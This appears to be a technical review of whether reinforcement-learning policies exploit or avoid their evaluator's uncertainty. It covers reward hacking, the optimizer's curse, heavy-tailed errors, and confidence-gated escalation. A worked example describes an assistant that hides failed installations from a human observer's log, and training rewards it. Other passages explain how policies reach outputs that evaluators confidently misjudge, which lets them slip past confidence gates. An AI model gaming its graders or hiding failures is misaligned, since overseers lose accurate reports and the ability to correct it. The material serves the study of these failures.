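# Whether trained policies learn to exploit or avoid their evaluator's uncertainty

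## Evaluators, uncertainty and what steering would mean

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs or actions, a scorer rates them, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds that were rated higher. The model being trained is the *policy*, a rule that turns inputs into outputs or actions. The scorer is the *evaluator*. It may be a person, a program that runs tests, a *reward model* (a model trained on human or AI preferences to give an output a numerical score) or a *judge* (a language model or classifier that assesses an output, often by returning a probability). Developers use reinforcement learning to turn a system that only continues text into one that answers questions, and to improve its mathematics and code.

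No evaluator is equally reliable on all outputs. A reward model fitted mostly to short English answers has little relevant data for scoring a long one in Finnish, and a reviewer who reads the first page of a file carefully may skim the tenth. Training updates a policy many times in whatever direction raises its score from such an evaluator. The policy might come to produce more outputs that the evaluator cannot score reliably, or fewer. It might also settle on outputs that the evaluator approves with full confidence but should reject. People can mean any of these when they ask whether a policy "steers" by its evaluator's uncertainty.

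### The training loop

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic recipe for language models in three steps. Developers first train a model to follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences, typically by asking people which of two answers to a prompt is better, and fit a reward model to the choices. Finally, the policy generates answers, the reward model rates them, and an optimizer adjusts the policy.

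The fitting usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of people preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between two hidden scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of two means A is chosen about 88 per cent of the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) points out that adding the same amount to every score for a prompt leaves these odds unchanged. The raw score therefore has no natural zero and cannot show that an answer is good in any absolute sense. It also has no error bar, because an ordinary reward model returns a single number whether the answer is familiar or bizarre.

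In the last step, the policy samples several outputs for each prompt in a batch, the evaluator scores them, and the optimizer changes the policy's parameters to make outputs with better scores more probable. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy. Two optimizers recur in the literature. PPO, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), limits how much any one update can gain by changing an output's probability, which removes the incentive for very large steps. GRPO, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), compares each output's score with the average for a group of outputs sampled for the same question, so it doesn't need the second network that PPO uses to estimate expected reward.

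Suppose four answers to one question score 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. GRPO subtracts the average (0.5) and divides by the standard deviation (about 0.28), so the best answer gets a push of about +1.4, the worst about −1.4, and the middle two nothing. If all four had scored 0.5, none would get a push. So when the evaluator is equally uncertain about every answer to a question, the optimizer has little to select on. Evaluator uncertainty matters for steering when it makes the answers' scores differ.

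The *proxy reward* is the score that drives the cycle. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", since developers want a good answer but can only compute a model's estimate of one. *Reward hacking* is getting a high proxy reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. To detect it, researchers use a more trusted score that they keep out of training, the *reference reward* (often called the "gold reward"). *Overoptimization* is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the reference reward falls. When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers often use that program instead of a reward model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that rewards from such programs are less noisy but usually capture only a narrow notion of quality.

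Because the proxy is imperfect, training commonly includes a *KL penalty*, a charge for moving away from the policy's starting distribution. The objective is then

$$\max_{\pi}\;\big[\,\bar{r}(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\,\big]$$

Here r̄(π) is the average of the proxy reward *r*(*x*, *y*) over the training prompts *x* and the outputs *y* that the policy π gives to them. The reference policy π_ref is usually the model before reinforcement learning. The KL term, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average over π's outputs of the logarithm of how much more likely each output is under π than under π_ref. It is zero when the two policies agree, and β sets how heavily it is penalized. Zhao interprets this penalty statistically, as keeping the policy near the region where the reward model had training data.

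For a fixed reward function this objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

with Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Real training only approximates it, but the formula is instructive. Take two answers of equal quality that the starting model produces equally often, and let the reward model overrate one of them by a single point. With β at 0.5, the ideal policy produces the overrated answer about 7.4 times as often as the other; with β at 2, about 1.6 times. An error in the score enters the exponent exactly as a real difference in quality does. And the formula contains no term for how reliable the score is. Under the plain objective, then, the evaluator's uncertainty can affect the policy only by way of the scores it produces, unless developers write it into the reward. Liu and colleagues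 describe one way to do so, which is to subtract from each score a multiple of an uncertainty estimate.

### What it means for an evaluator to be unsure

An evaluator's uncertainty can be *aleatoric*, meaning that no further information would reduce it, or *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. No further information helps predict how a fair coin will land. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether *kichwa* means "head" or "tail", but can find out by looking the word up.

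Evaluators face both kinds of uncertainty. If people split evenly over which of two poems is better, a reward model that predicts an even split is correct, and more labels will only confirm the split. If the output is a program in a language that the training data hardly covered, more labels would help. In the question about steering, evaluator uncertainty means this second kind, which is how unreliable the score is because the evaluator lacks knowledge or data, whether or not it reports any doubt. A judge's answer of 50 per cent does not, on its own, show which kind is present. Hüllermeier and Waegeman borrow the example of a weather forecaster who can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50 per cent, and on another day have only a weak basis for an estimate of 20 per cent. A policy whose outputs increasingly draw verdicts near 50 per cent may therefore be moving into matters of taste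 rather than into areas the judge knows little about.

The line between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than in the coin example. Disagreement among raters looks like noise until someone records which raters are specialists, which makes part of it predictable. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) argues that whether an uncertainty counts as reducible depends heavily on what one defines as knowledge. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review for physicists, adds that physics and machine learning use "model" to mean different things, and so disagree about what is uncertain. For trained evaluators, the practical test of whether uncertainty is reducible is whether more labelled examples of that type of output would improve the score.

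Unlike in a fixed dataset, the correct score can also change during training. A *process reward model* scores a partial solution by the chance that the policy will complete it correctly, and that chance changes as the policy does. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) therefore splits the error into the reward model's error on the old policy and the change in success rate from the old policy to the new one. Suppose the old policy correctly completed a half-written proof 60 per cent of the time, the new one does so 80 per cent of the time, and the reward model predicts 65 per cent. The prediction was 5 points too high for the old policy, but because the policy has improved by 20 points, it is now 15 points too low. More data about the old policy could correct only the 5-point error.

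A judge's reported confidence is reliable if the judge is *calibrated*, meaning that 80 per cent of the verdicts it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right, and likewise at other levels. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) lists the usual measures. Expected calibration error groups verdicts by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability that a verdict is right and the outcome, which is one if the verdict is right and zero if it is wrong. A judge that is 90 per cent confident in each of a hundred verdicts and gets seventy right has a calibration error of 0.20 and a Brier score of 0.25. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) notes that language-model judges tend to be overconfident, as in this example.

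A perfectly calibrated judge can still be unable to tell good answers from bad ones. For example, a judge that gives every answer a 70 per cent chance of being right is perfectly calibrated on a set where 70 per cent of the answers are right. Calibration also depends on the population of outputs, and reinforcement learning changes that population. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) concludes that a reward that is accurate on a fixed benchmark can fail once the policy reaches new kinds of answers, so the reward has to be checked on the policy's own outputs, collected during training.

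Researchers cannot observe an evaluator's unreliability directly without a trusted answer for every output, so they estimate it, mostly in one of three ways.

- **Disagreement within an ensemble.** Developers train several reward models that differ in their random starting point or their data, and take the spread of their scores. A wide spread suggests that the training data did not settle the matter. A narrow one is weaker evidence, because models that learned the same bias agree with each other while being wrong.
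- **A judge's stated probability.** This costs almost nothing, since the judge produces it anyway. Zhao's warning about classifiers applies here: the probabilities are relative scores among the options on offer, and networks can be confidently wrong far from their training data.
- **Distance from the training data.** Here the estimate comes from how unlike the evaluator's training examples an output is, often as measured in the evaluator's internal representation. Distance detects novelty, and a novel output may still be easy to score. Divergence from the starting policy sometimes serves as a rough substitute.

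The three can disagree about the same output. An odd answer may be far from the training data and still get the same high score from every member of an ensemble. So a finding that a policy sought or avoided "uncertainty" applies primarily to the estimate the researchers used.

### Right or wrong, sure or unsure

An evaluator's verdict can be right or wrong, and the evaluator can be confident or unsure in either case. The same is true of a cashier checking whether a banknote is real.

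| Verdict | Confidence | The cashier |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Sure | accepts an ordinary note at a glance, and it is genuine |
| Right | Unsure | hesitates over an old design, accepts it, and it is genuine |
| Wrong | Unsure | hesitates over a worn note, accepts it to keep the queue moving, and it is forged |
| Wrong | Sure | accepts a well-made forgery at a glance |

The last row is a *confident miss*, a bad output that the evaluator approves with high confidence. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) calls a model's low-confidence errors "known unknowns" and its high-confidence errors "unknown unknowns". In its example, a classifier that has seen only black dogs and only white or brown cats learns to go by colour, so it labels a white dog "cat" with high confidence. Confidence scores are therefore typically little help in finding unknown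 unknowns. The paper also assumes that these errors cluster, as the white dogs do, instead of scattering at random. Clustering helps someone auditing a classifier, but it is a problem under reinforcement learning, because a policy can be rewarded repeatedly for overrated outputs in the same cluster, and repeated reward shifts the policy towards them.

A judge can also err by rejecting a correct answer or accepting an incorrect one, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives each error its own rate. Wrongful rejection withholds reward from good work and may push a policy away from it, while wrongful acceptance rewards bad work. Each rate is an average over the outputs the judge sees, so neither is a fixed property of the judge. If a policy finds the particular incorrect answers that the judge accepts, the rate of wrongful acceptance rises even though the judge hasn't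 changed.

Being unsure and being exploitable are therefore different properties. An evaluator is exploitable if it overrates some bad output, the policy can produce that output, and the overrating is consistent enough for updates to build on. None of these conditions requires the evaluator to be unsure. A cashier who checks banknotes only by feel is seldom unsure, but a forger with the right paper can easily cheat him. A judge that gives every confusing answer a middling score may be unsure about many outputs, but a policy gains nothing by confusing it if clear answers score higher. A judge's reported confidence can also be wrong without any policy exploiting the error. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) studies a correction to a judge's confidence that is fitted on one task and applied to another, and describes the resulting failure as one that arises without any optimization against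 the judge.

Average accuracy also does not determine whether a reward model can be exploited. Liu and colleagues observe that what matters is the loss of true quality at the output the optimizer picks, and it picks by score. A reward model can be accurate on nearly all the answers in its test set and still be badly wrong about the few kinds of answer that training favours.

### Three senses of steering

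Suppose that a policy does produce more outputs of the kind that its evaluator scores unreliably. At least three processes could be responsible.

*Drift* is movement that arises from selection alone. Some outputs get undeserved high scores and the optimizer makes them more likely, which doesn't require the policy to represent the evaluator. The evidence for drift is a gradual change over training in the share of outputs that are scored unreliably. A run from the same starting point with a more accurate evaluator should not show the same change. Telling a drifting policy something new about its evaluator should not change what it does.

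A *learned rule* is a response to features of the input or output that happen to coincide with the evaluator's uncertainty. For example, a policy might learn to write longer answers to medical questions because its judge scored long medical answers leniently. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on what training selects for, describes such "cognitive patterns" as computations activated by particular contexts, and gives the example of a robot that reaches for trash whenever its trash detector fires. To test for a learned rule, experimenters make the judge reliable on medical questions, or move its weakness to legal questions, and then test the policy before any retraining. A policy that follows a learned rule will still write longer answers to medical questions.

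*Strategy* is behaviour that depends on what the policy believes about its evaluator. Experimenters would see it if the policy's behaviour changed when they altered only that belief, for instance by telling the policy that the grader cannot read tables, while keeping the task and the actual grader the same. Training should never have rewarded exploiting that weakness, because otherwise the policy could be following a learned rule triggered by the sentence about the grader. Strategy overlaps with *reward-seeking*, in which the policy chooses behaviour according to what it believes the grader will reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* places reward-seeking in a wider family of motives. The essay on behavioral selection mentions a related probe, the "honest test", in which developers credibly offer high reward for something harmful or useless and see whether the policy accepts.

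Even a clear positive result on such a test has limited meaning. The essay ascribes motivations to a system as a way of modeling its inputs and outputs, without claiming that anything like a motivation exists inside it. "Strategy" is best read the same way. The processes can also occur together or in sequence. For example, drift may produce the rewarded examples from which a rule forms. A rising share of doubtful outputs is, on its own, consistent with all three processes.

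A policy may also learn to *avoid* its evaluator's uncertainty. If outputs the evaluator is unsure about score lower, selection alone will make them rarer, and a policy with accurate beliefs about its evaluator could also avoid them on purpose. This may be the safer outcome if the policy gets there by writing answers that are clearer and easier to check. But the evaluator also reports no uncertainty about outputs it confidently misjudges. A policy that moved toward those outputs would get past a *confidence gate*, a threshold that sends only the evaluator's unsure verdicts to a stronger evaluator. Falling uncertainty is therefore ambiguous without the reference reward. If the reference reward rises as uncertainty falls, the policy has probably improved. If it stays flat or drops, the policy is probably moving toward outputs on which the evaluator is confident and wrong.

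## What theory predicts about the direction of steering

The simplest reason to expect drift toward unreliable scores comes from decision analysis and does not depend on neural networks. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that when someone picks the option with the highest estimated value, it will on average be worth less than estimated, even if each individual estimate is unbiased. This happens because picking the highest estimate selects for overestimation as well as for value.

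### Picking the highest score

The proof is short. Let μ_i be the true value of option *i* and V_i its estimate, and suppose that each estimate is right on average. Call the option with the highest estimate *p* (for "picked") and the one that is truly best *b*. Then

$$V_p-\mu_p\;\ge\;V_p-\mu_b\;\ge\;V_b-\mu_b$$

The left inequality holds because no option is truly worth more than *b*, and the right one because no option has a higher estimate than *p*. The right-hand side averages zero over the errors because the estimate of *b* is unbiased, so the overestimate of the picked option averages at least zero. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) presents the argument in this form and reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for the size of the overestimate. When the options are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the winning estimate is too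 high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten.

Real differences between the options reduce the effect, because the best option is then chosen more often. The reduction is smaller than Smith and Winkler first thought. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) reports an error in the original simulation. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22, even though the best option is chosen 73 per cent of the time.

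The curse comes from errors that differ between options, so errors that the options share also matter less. If a reward model overrates every answer to a question by the same amount, the comparison among the answers doesn't change.

Selecting the highest-scoring output favours uncertain options when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose 100 outputs are all truly worth 0. The evaluator scores 90 of them with an error whose standard deviation is 0.2, and the other 10 with an error whose standard deviation is 1.0. All the errors are independent, normal and zero on average. The best of 90 normal draws is on average about 2.47 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score in the reliable group averages about 0.49. The best score among the 10 uncertain outputs averages about 1.54. The top-scoring output comes from the uncertain group about 97 per cent of the time, even though the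 selection rule doesn't use any information about which outputs are uncertain.

An obvious correction is to subtract *k* standard deviations from each score. The expected best scores of the two groups are then equal when

$$0.49-0.2k=1.54-k$$

which gives a *k* of about 1.3. Even there the uncertain tenth still supplies nearly half the winners. And the balancing value isn't a constant of the evaluator. With ten times as many outputs, 900 reliable and 100 uncertain, it rises to about 2.3, because a longer search reaches further into the tails of the errors. A penalty that was adequate for light optimization can be too small for heavy optimization.

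The correction also assumes that the evaluator estimates its own error accurately. Suppose that five of the 90 supposedly reliable outputs have an error with a standard deviation of 1.0, but the evaluator reports 0.2 for them, as it does for the other 85. With *k* at 1.3, the best adjusted score among those five averages about 0.90, compared with about 0.24 for the ten outputs with acknowledged uncertainty and about 0.23 for the reliable ones. Most of the winners now come from these five outputs out of 100. The penalty has shifted selection from outputs with high reported uncertainty to outputs scored with high confidence but large errors. This is the simplest way, in theory, for confident misses to arise, and it requires no strategic behavior by the policy.

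### The same effect under a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning changes the probabilities of outputs instead of picking a single output. Under a KL penalty, the ideal policy's multiplier, e^(r/β), rises more when an output is overrated than it falls when the output is underrated by the same amount. At β = 0.5, overrating an output by one point contributes a factor of 7.4, while underrating it by one point contributes a factor of 0.14. These factors average 3.8, so a pair of outputs with opposite errors gains probability overall.

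For a region that contains many outputs, all truly worth 0 and with normal errors of variance σ², the average multiplier is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]=e^{\sigma^2/2\beta^2}$$

Apply this to a policy that starts with 10 per cent of its probability on the uncertain region and 90 per cent on the reliable one. With β at 0.5, the multipliers are e² ≈ 7.39 for the uncertain region and e^0.08 ≈ 1.08 for the reliable one. The uncertain region's new share is

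$$\frac{0.1\times 7.39}{0.1\times 7.39+0.9\times 1.08}\approx 0.43$$

The region grows from 10 to about 43 per cent of the policy's output. With a stronger penalty (β = 2) it reaches only 11 per cent, and with a weaker one (β = 0.25) it reaches more than 99 per cent. Within each region, the policy also comes to favour outputs whose proxy scores are too high by chance. At β = 0.5, its average proxy reward rises from 0 to about 0.91 while the true value of its outputs stays at 0. This is a simple analogue of the overoptimization that researchers have measured in trained models.

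Subtracting *k* standard deviations also works here. The balancing value of *k* is (σ₁ + σ₂)/(2β), where σ₁ and σ₂ are the error sizes in the two regions, which is 1.2 at β = 0.5 and 2.4 at β = 0.25. As with the longer search, harder optimization requires a larger penalty to keep the policy where it started.

Both calculations assume that the evaluator makes the same error each time it scores a given output. If its errors are instead random noise, as when a judge grades the same answer differently on each reading, they largely average out over many updates, because the objective depends on the average score. Over a long run, the errors that attract a policy are those that recur whenever it produces the same kind of output.

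### Scores that remove the curse

The curse is not inevitable. Smith and Winkler propose what they call "disciplined skepticism", which is to treat an estimate as evidence about the true value and combine it with what one believed beforehand. The result is a *posterior mean*, the expected true value given the estimate. For normal distributions the calculation is simple. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on automated prompt optimization, uses it to correct its own measured gain of 29.4 per cent, which had come from repeatedly choosing the best of several noisy results. If true values vary around a mean μ with variance τ², and option *i* gets an estimate *y_i* with error variance *s_i*², then the posterior mean is

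$$\mu+b_i\,(y_i-\mu),\qquad b_i=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s_i^2}$$

A precise estimate keeps most of its distance from the average, and a noisy one falls back nearly all the way.

Suppose the hundred outputs differ in true value, with a standard deviation of 0.5 around zero. Selection on raw scores still picks an uncertain output about 70 per cent of the time, even though the top-scoring uncertain output is worth only 0.34 on average and the top-scoring reliable one is worth 1.15. Shrinkage multiplies the uncertain scores by 0.2 and the reliable ones by 0.86. The top score in each group then matches that output's true value on average, and nearly every winner comes from the reliable group. Correct scoring therefore steers selection away from uncertainty without an explicit penalty, because a noisy measurement is weak evidence that an output is exceptional. The same holds with a KL penalty, since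 the reward enters that objective as an average.

Correct posterior means are hard to get. Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions are supposed to come from. The guarantee holds relative to the prior used in the calculation, and a posterior mean based on a bad prior is another score with errors in it. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, who work on large-scale online experiments at Meta, warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) that Bayesian analysis is sensitive to the prior, and arguably more so under selection. Reward models have two further problems. The usual fitting method that Liu and colleagues describe is maximum likelihood, which by itself does not shrink estimates toward a prior. Also, a prior that suits the starting policy's outputs may be wrong for the outputs that training later produces.

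*Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the best correction depends on whether the aim is to choose the best option or to estimate what the chosen option is worth. Both aims arise in training. The optimizer needs scores that rank outputs well, while a developer who uses the reward curve to measure progress needs scores that are accurate for the outputs the optimizer has favoured.

### Rare, very large errors

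The examples so far used normal errors, for which very large values are extremely rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked what happens when they are less rare. An error *X* is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{tx}\,\Pr(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every }t>0$$

Normal errors are *light-tailed*. For heavy-tailed errors the average multiplier from the KL calculation is infinite, however large β is.

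When the evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can gain a lot of proxy reward by changing very little. Suppose the chance that the evaluator overrates an output by more than *x* points is 1/x². Outputs overrated by more than 1,000 points then make up one in a million of the starting policy's outputs. A policy that produces them one time in a hundred gains at least 10 points of average proxy reward, with a KL divergence from the starting policy of only about 0.08. If it instead produced outputs overrated by more than a million points one time in 100,000, it would again gain about 10 points, and the KL divergence would fall below 0.0002. If the errors were normal with standard deviation 1, producing outputs overrated by more than 1,000 points one time in a hundred would require a KL divergence of about 5,000.

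Kwa and colleagues prove in general that if the starting policy's reward is heavy-tailed, then for any target reward and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit. If the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward and true quality is light-tailed, such a policy can have enormous proxy reward and be no better than the starting model. They call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. But if error and true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty raises true quality without bound, even though the policy also picks up errors. So a policy can improve while moving toward unreliable scores.

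To see which case real reward models resemble, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models gave to 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. They also ran an automated search for sequences that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, would score highly. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. If a policy produced the best sequence from the search one time in a hundred, its KL would rise by about 13 units and its average reward by only about 0.02. This is reassuring about those models, but the tests measured the distribution of scores, and the distribution of errors has to be inferred from it. Kwa and colleagues also expect that error and quality are not independent in practice, in which case improvement is no longer guaranteed. A bounded score, such as a judge's probability, rules out the catastrophic case but not the ordinary curse.

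For steering, a standard deviation is an incomplete summary of risk. Two regions can have the same average squared error while one contains a few grossly overrated outputs, and a strongly optimized policy will move toward that region.

### Whether something exploitable must exist

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a discouraging theorem about whether an evaluator can be accurate enough to have no exploitable errors. The paper studies *world models*, learned simulations of how an environment responds to actions, in which a policy can be trained or can plan. It calls a world model exploitable if some pair of policies has one ranking in the model and the opposite ranking in reality. The same definition applies to a proxy reward and a true reward in one environment.

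The theorem concerns two ways of valuing policies, neither of which gives every policy the same value. If they do not rank all policies identically, and the set of policies contains an *open* subset, they must strictly disagree about some pair, each ranking a different policy higher. Roughly, the second condition means that the set includes some policy together with every slight adjustment of that policy's action probabilities. Intuitively, each way of valuing has a direction of steepest improvement at any policy. Unless the two directions coincide, some small adjustment raises one value and lowers the other. If they coincide everywhere, the two rankings are the same. The proof covers the set of all nearly optimal policies, so good performance does not remove the problem. It also recovers an earlier theorem by Skalse and colleagues about reward hacking.

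This is an existence result. It doesn't mention the evaluator's uncertainty, and it leaves open how large the disagreement is or whether training would ever find it. To address size, the paper ignores any reversal in which either side's preference is worth no more than ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, and transition probabilities wrong by at most δ (in total variation distance), larger reversals are impossible as long as the effective planning horizon is no longer than

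$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

For a tolerance of 1 and an error of 1 per cent, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate extends it only to 101. Small errors thus accumulate over long tasks. The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and its horizon bound applies to simulated environments, not to a judge's verdicts. The conclusion that an imperfect score will almost always misrank some policies does carry over to judges. The practical question is whether training moves toward those policies.

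### Errors that training barely notices

It often may not. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, follow where probability goes while a policy is learning, instead of solving for the ideal end point. They study a simplified policy with one prompt, exact gradients and a fixed list of outputs. If the outputs' features don't overlap, the policy's tendency to produce output *y* (its *logit*, the number that determines the output's probability) changes at the rate

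$$\pi(y)\,\big[r(y)-V(\pi)\big]$$

where π(y) is the output's current probability, r(y) its proxy reward and V(π) the policy's current average reward. The first factor explains why many errors do little harm. An output that the policy produces 20 per cent of the time and that scores 0.1 above average gets a push of 0.02. One that it produces once in 10,000 tries gets a push of 0.0001, even if the evaluator overrates it by a full point.

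The paper proves that if the proxy differs from the true reward only on outputs that are improbable enough at the start, training on either reward yields nearly the same policy. This weakens the argument from the optimizer's curse, because outputs far from the evaluator's training data are often rare under the starting policy, and errors on them may never be reinforced. But the guarantee holds only for a limited time, because the starting probability that counts as "improbable enough" shrinks exponentially with the length of training. Outputs that begin as rare can also become common for other reasons. Underrating an output that isn't among the best is also usually harmless, since outputs with below-average scores generally don't gain probability.

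Some scoring errors even help training. In one simulation, the best output was worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the policy started out more likely to produce the mediocre output than the best one. When trained on these true values, the policy first concentrated on the mediocre output and stalled there. When the experimenters wrongly scored the mediocre output −1, the policy moved directly to the best one. Such an error can prevent an arbitrarily long delay, according to the paper's main theorem.

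An experiment tested the idea on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model that had to satisfy two writing constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier than the other at the outset, giving half credit for each could leave the model satisfying only the easier one, whereas rewarding only full success could teach it both. The theory also explains why error counts are a poor way to predict which reward models make good trainers, but it does not yet provide a good way. Accuracy measures that ignore harmless errors usually did better than standard ones, though their correlation with actual improvement stayed below 0.4.

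Under the same equation, a judge that gives middling scores to outputs it cannot assess can steer a policy toward such outputs early in training and away from them later. Suppose the judge gives them 0.5. When the policy's average score is 0.3, these outputs score above average and become more likely, but once the average reaches 0.7, they score below it and become less likely. If the policy can produce unassessable answers much more easily than excellent ones, it may stall on them, just as it stalled on the mediocre output.

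### An observer who sees part of the work

In all of these models the evaluator's error was simply given. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, derive it from what a human evaluator can and cannot see. The policy acts in a world whose full history is *s*, with true return G(s), the total reward earned along the way. The observer sees only O(s), perhaps a log file, and forms a belief about which histories could have produced it. The return as it looks to the observer is the average over that belief B:

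$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim B(\cdot\mid O(s))}\big[G(s')\big]$$

If the observer compares logs by this standard and developers train on the comparisons as though the observer had seen everything, the best policy under the training objective is the one with the highest average G_obs. J denotes a policy's true average return, and J_obs denotes its average apparent return.

For any history, the *overestimation error* is the amount by which the apparent return exceeds the true return, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which the apparent return falls short of the true return, or zero if it doesn't. Let E⁺ and E⁻ be their averages under a policy. Relative to another policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher E⁺ and a higher apparent return. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower E⁻ and a lower true return, sacrificing real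 value to avoid looking worse than it is. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next step.

Their Theorem 4.5 concerns the case in which what the observer sees depends only on the history, with no randomness. Take a policy that is best by apparent return but not by true return, and compare it with one that is best by true return but not by apparent return. The policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is mostly bookkeeping. By definition,

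$$J_{\text{obs}}=J+E^{+}-E^{-}$$

The policy that looks best has the higher apparent return, J_obs, and the lower true return, J, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. This requires a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both. Deceptive inflation is a higher E⁺ together with the higher J_obs, and overjustification is a lower E⁻ together with the lower J.

The paper's main example is an assistant that installs software while the observer reads the log. Installing a driver succeeds and earns 1 point. The assistant can then stop, or attempt a second installation that earns 10 points if it works and loses 5 if it fails. It can make the attempt with error messages shown or hidden, and a hidden failure costs an extra *r* points because the user dislikes concealment. If the log contains nothing about the second installation, the observer cannot tell whether the assistant stopped or hid a failure. Let the observer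 put probability *h* on a hidden failure. The silent log then looks worth 1 − h(5 + r), while a visible failure is worth −4 in total. Hiding failures pays whenever the silent log looks better, which is when

$$h<\frac{5}{5+r}$$

When *r* = 1, the threshold is 83 per cent, so an observer who is 80 per cent sure that silence conceals a failure still rewards concealment, because a probable failure looks slightly better than a certain one. The table gives the returns when the second installation works half the time, *r* is 1 and *h* is 50 per cent.

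| After installing the driver, the assistant | True average return | Apparent average return |
|---|---|---|
| stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| attempts the second installation, errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| attempts the second installation, errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Training selects the case in the last row, where the policy steers toward the observer's uncertainty because hiding errors replaces a clearly bad outcome with an ambiguous one.

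Greater suspicion does not always help. Suppose that the second installation works only 10 per cent of the time, so the assistant should stop, and that the observer is 90 per cent sure a silent log hides a failure. Stopping is worth 1, but it leaves a silent log, so the observer values it at −4.4. An open attempt is worth −2.5, and the observer values it correctly. Training therefore selects the open attempt, which usually fails, because it shows that nothing was hidden. The policy avoids the observer's uncertainty but does worse than if it had stopped.

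In another example, no level of trust in a quiet log leads to the right behaviour. The assistant should install a package quietly, but a quiet success leaves the same log as not trying. Suppose the second step works half the time and detailed logging carries a 1-point penalty. The policy then learns to skip the installation if the observer thinks a quiet log has more than a 30 per cent chance of meaning success, and to produce an unwanted detailed log if the observer thinks the chance is lower.

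Lang and colleagues confirmed the hiding threshold in small simulations with a synthetic observer. They then tried a learning method that accounts for the observer's limited view. It chose the right action in three of four settings where ordinary training chose the wrong one, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. The remaining failure reflects a limit that they also prove. Even with unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of the observer's beliefs, some different goals would produce exactly the same feedback, and no learning method can tell them apart without further assumptions.

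The exception in this model is an observer who knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly about the environment. For that observer, apparent and true average returns would be equal, much as correct posterior means remove the optimizer's curse. The observer would expect hidden failures from a policy that hides them, and would rate silence lower. But the policy changes throughout training, so the observer's beliefs would have to change with it, and Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

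### The treatment of doubt sets the direction

Lang's observer averages over the possibilities, but developers can choose other rules under which the same uncertainty can push a policy the opposite way. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* reviews earlier algorithms that steer in each direction. Algorithms such as E³ and R-Max are optimistic about poorly understood parts of an environment, so the policy explores them, while MOReL is pessimistic and treats highly uncertain transitions as leading to a dead end, so the policy avoids them. Optimism makes sense when exploration yields true rewards that correct the estimate. A fixed reward model gets no such correction, so training keeps reinforcing a favourable guess.

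*Escalation* to a stronger evaluator when the usual one is uncertain, as with a confidence gate, makes doubt useful for good outputs and harmful for bad ones. Suppose that the usual evaluator, when it decides alone, approves 60 per cent of both good and bad outputs of some difficult type, while the stronger one approves 95 per cent of the good outputs and 5 per cent of the bad ones. If 80 per cent of such outputs trigger escalation, 88 per cent of the good ones and 16 per cent of the bad ones are approved. If only 10 per cent trigger it, the figures are 64 and 55 per cent. A policy that cannot do the task well therefore has an incentive to find answers that the usual evaluator approves confidently. Also using the stronger evaluator on random cases would weaken that incentive, because confident approval would no longer guarantee that an answer avoids the stronger evaluator.

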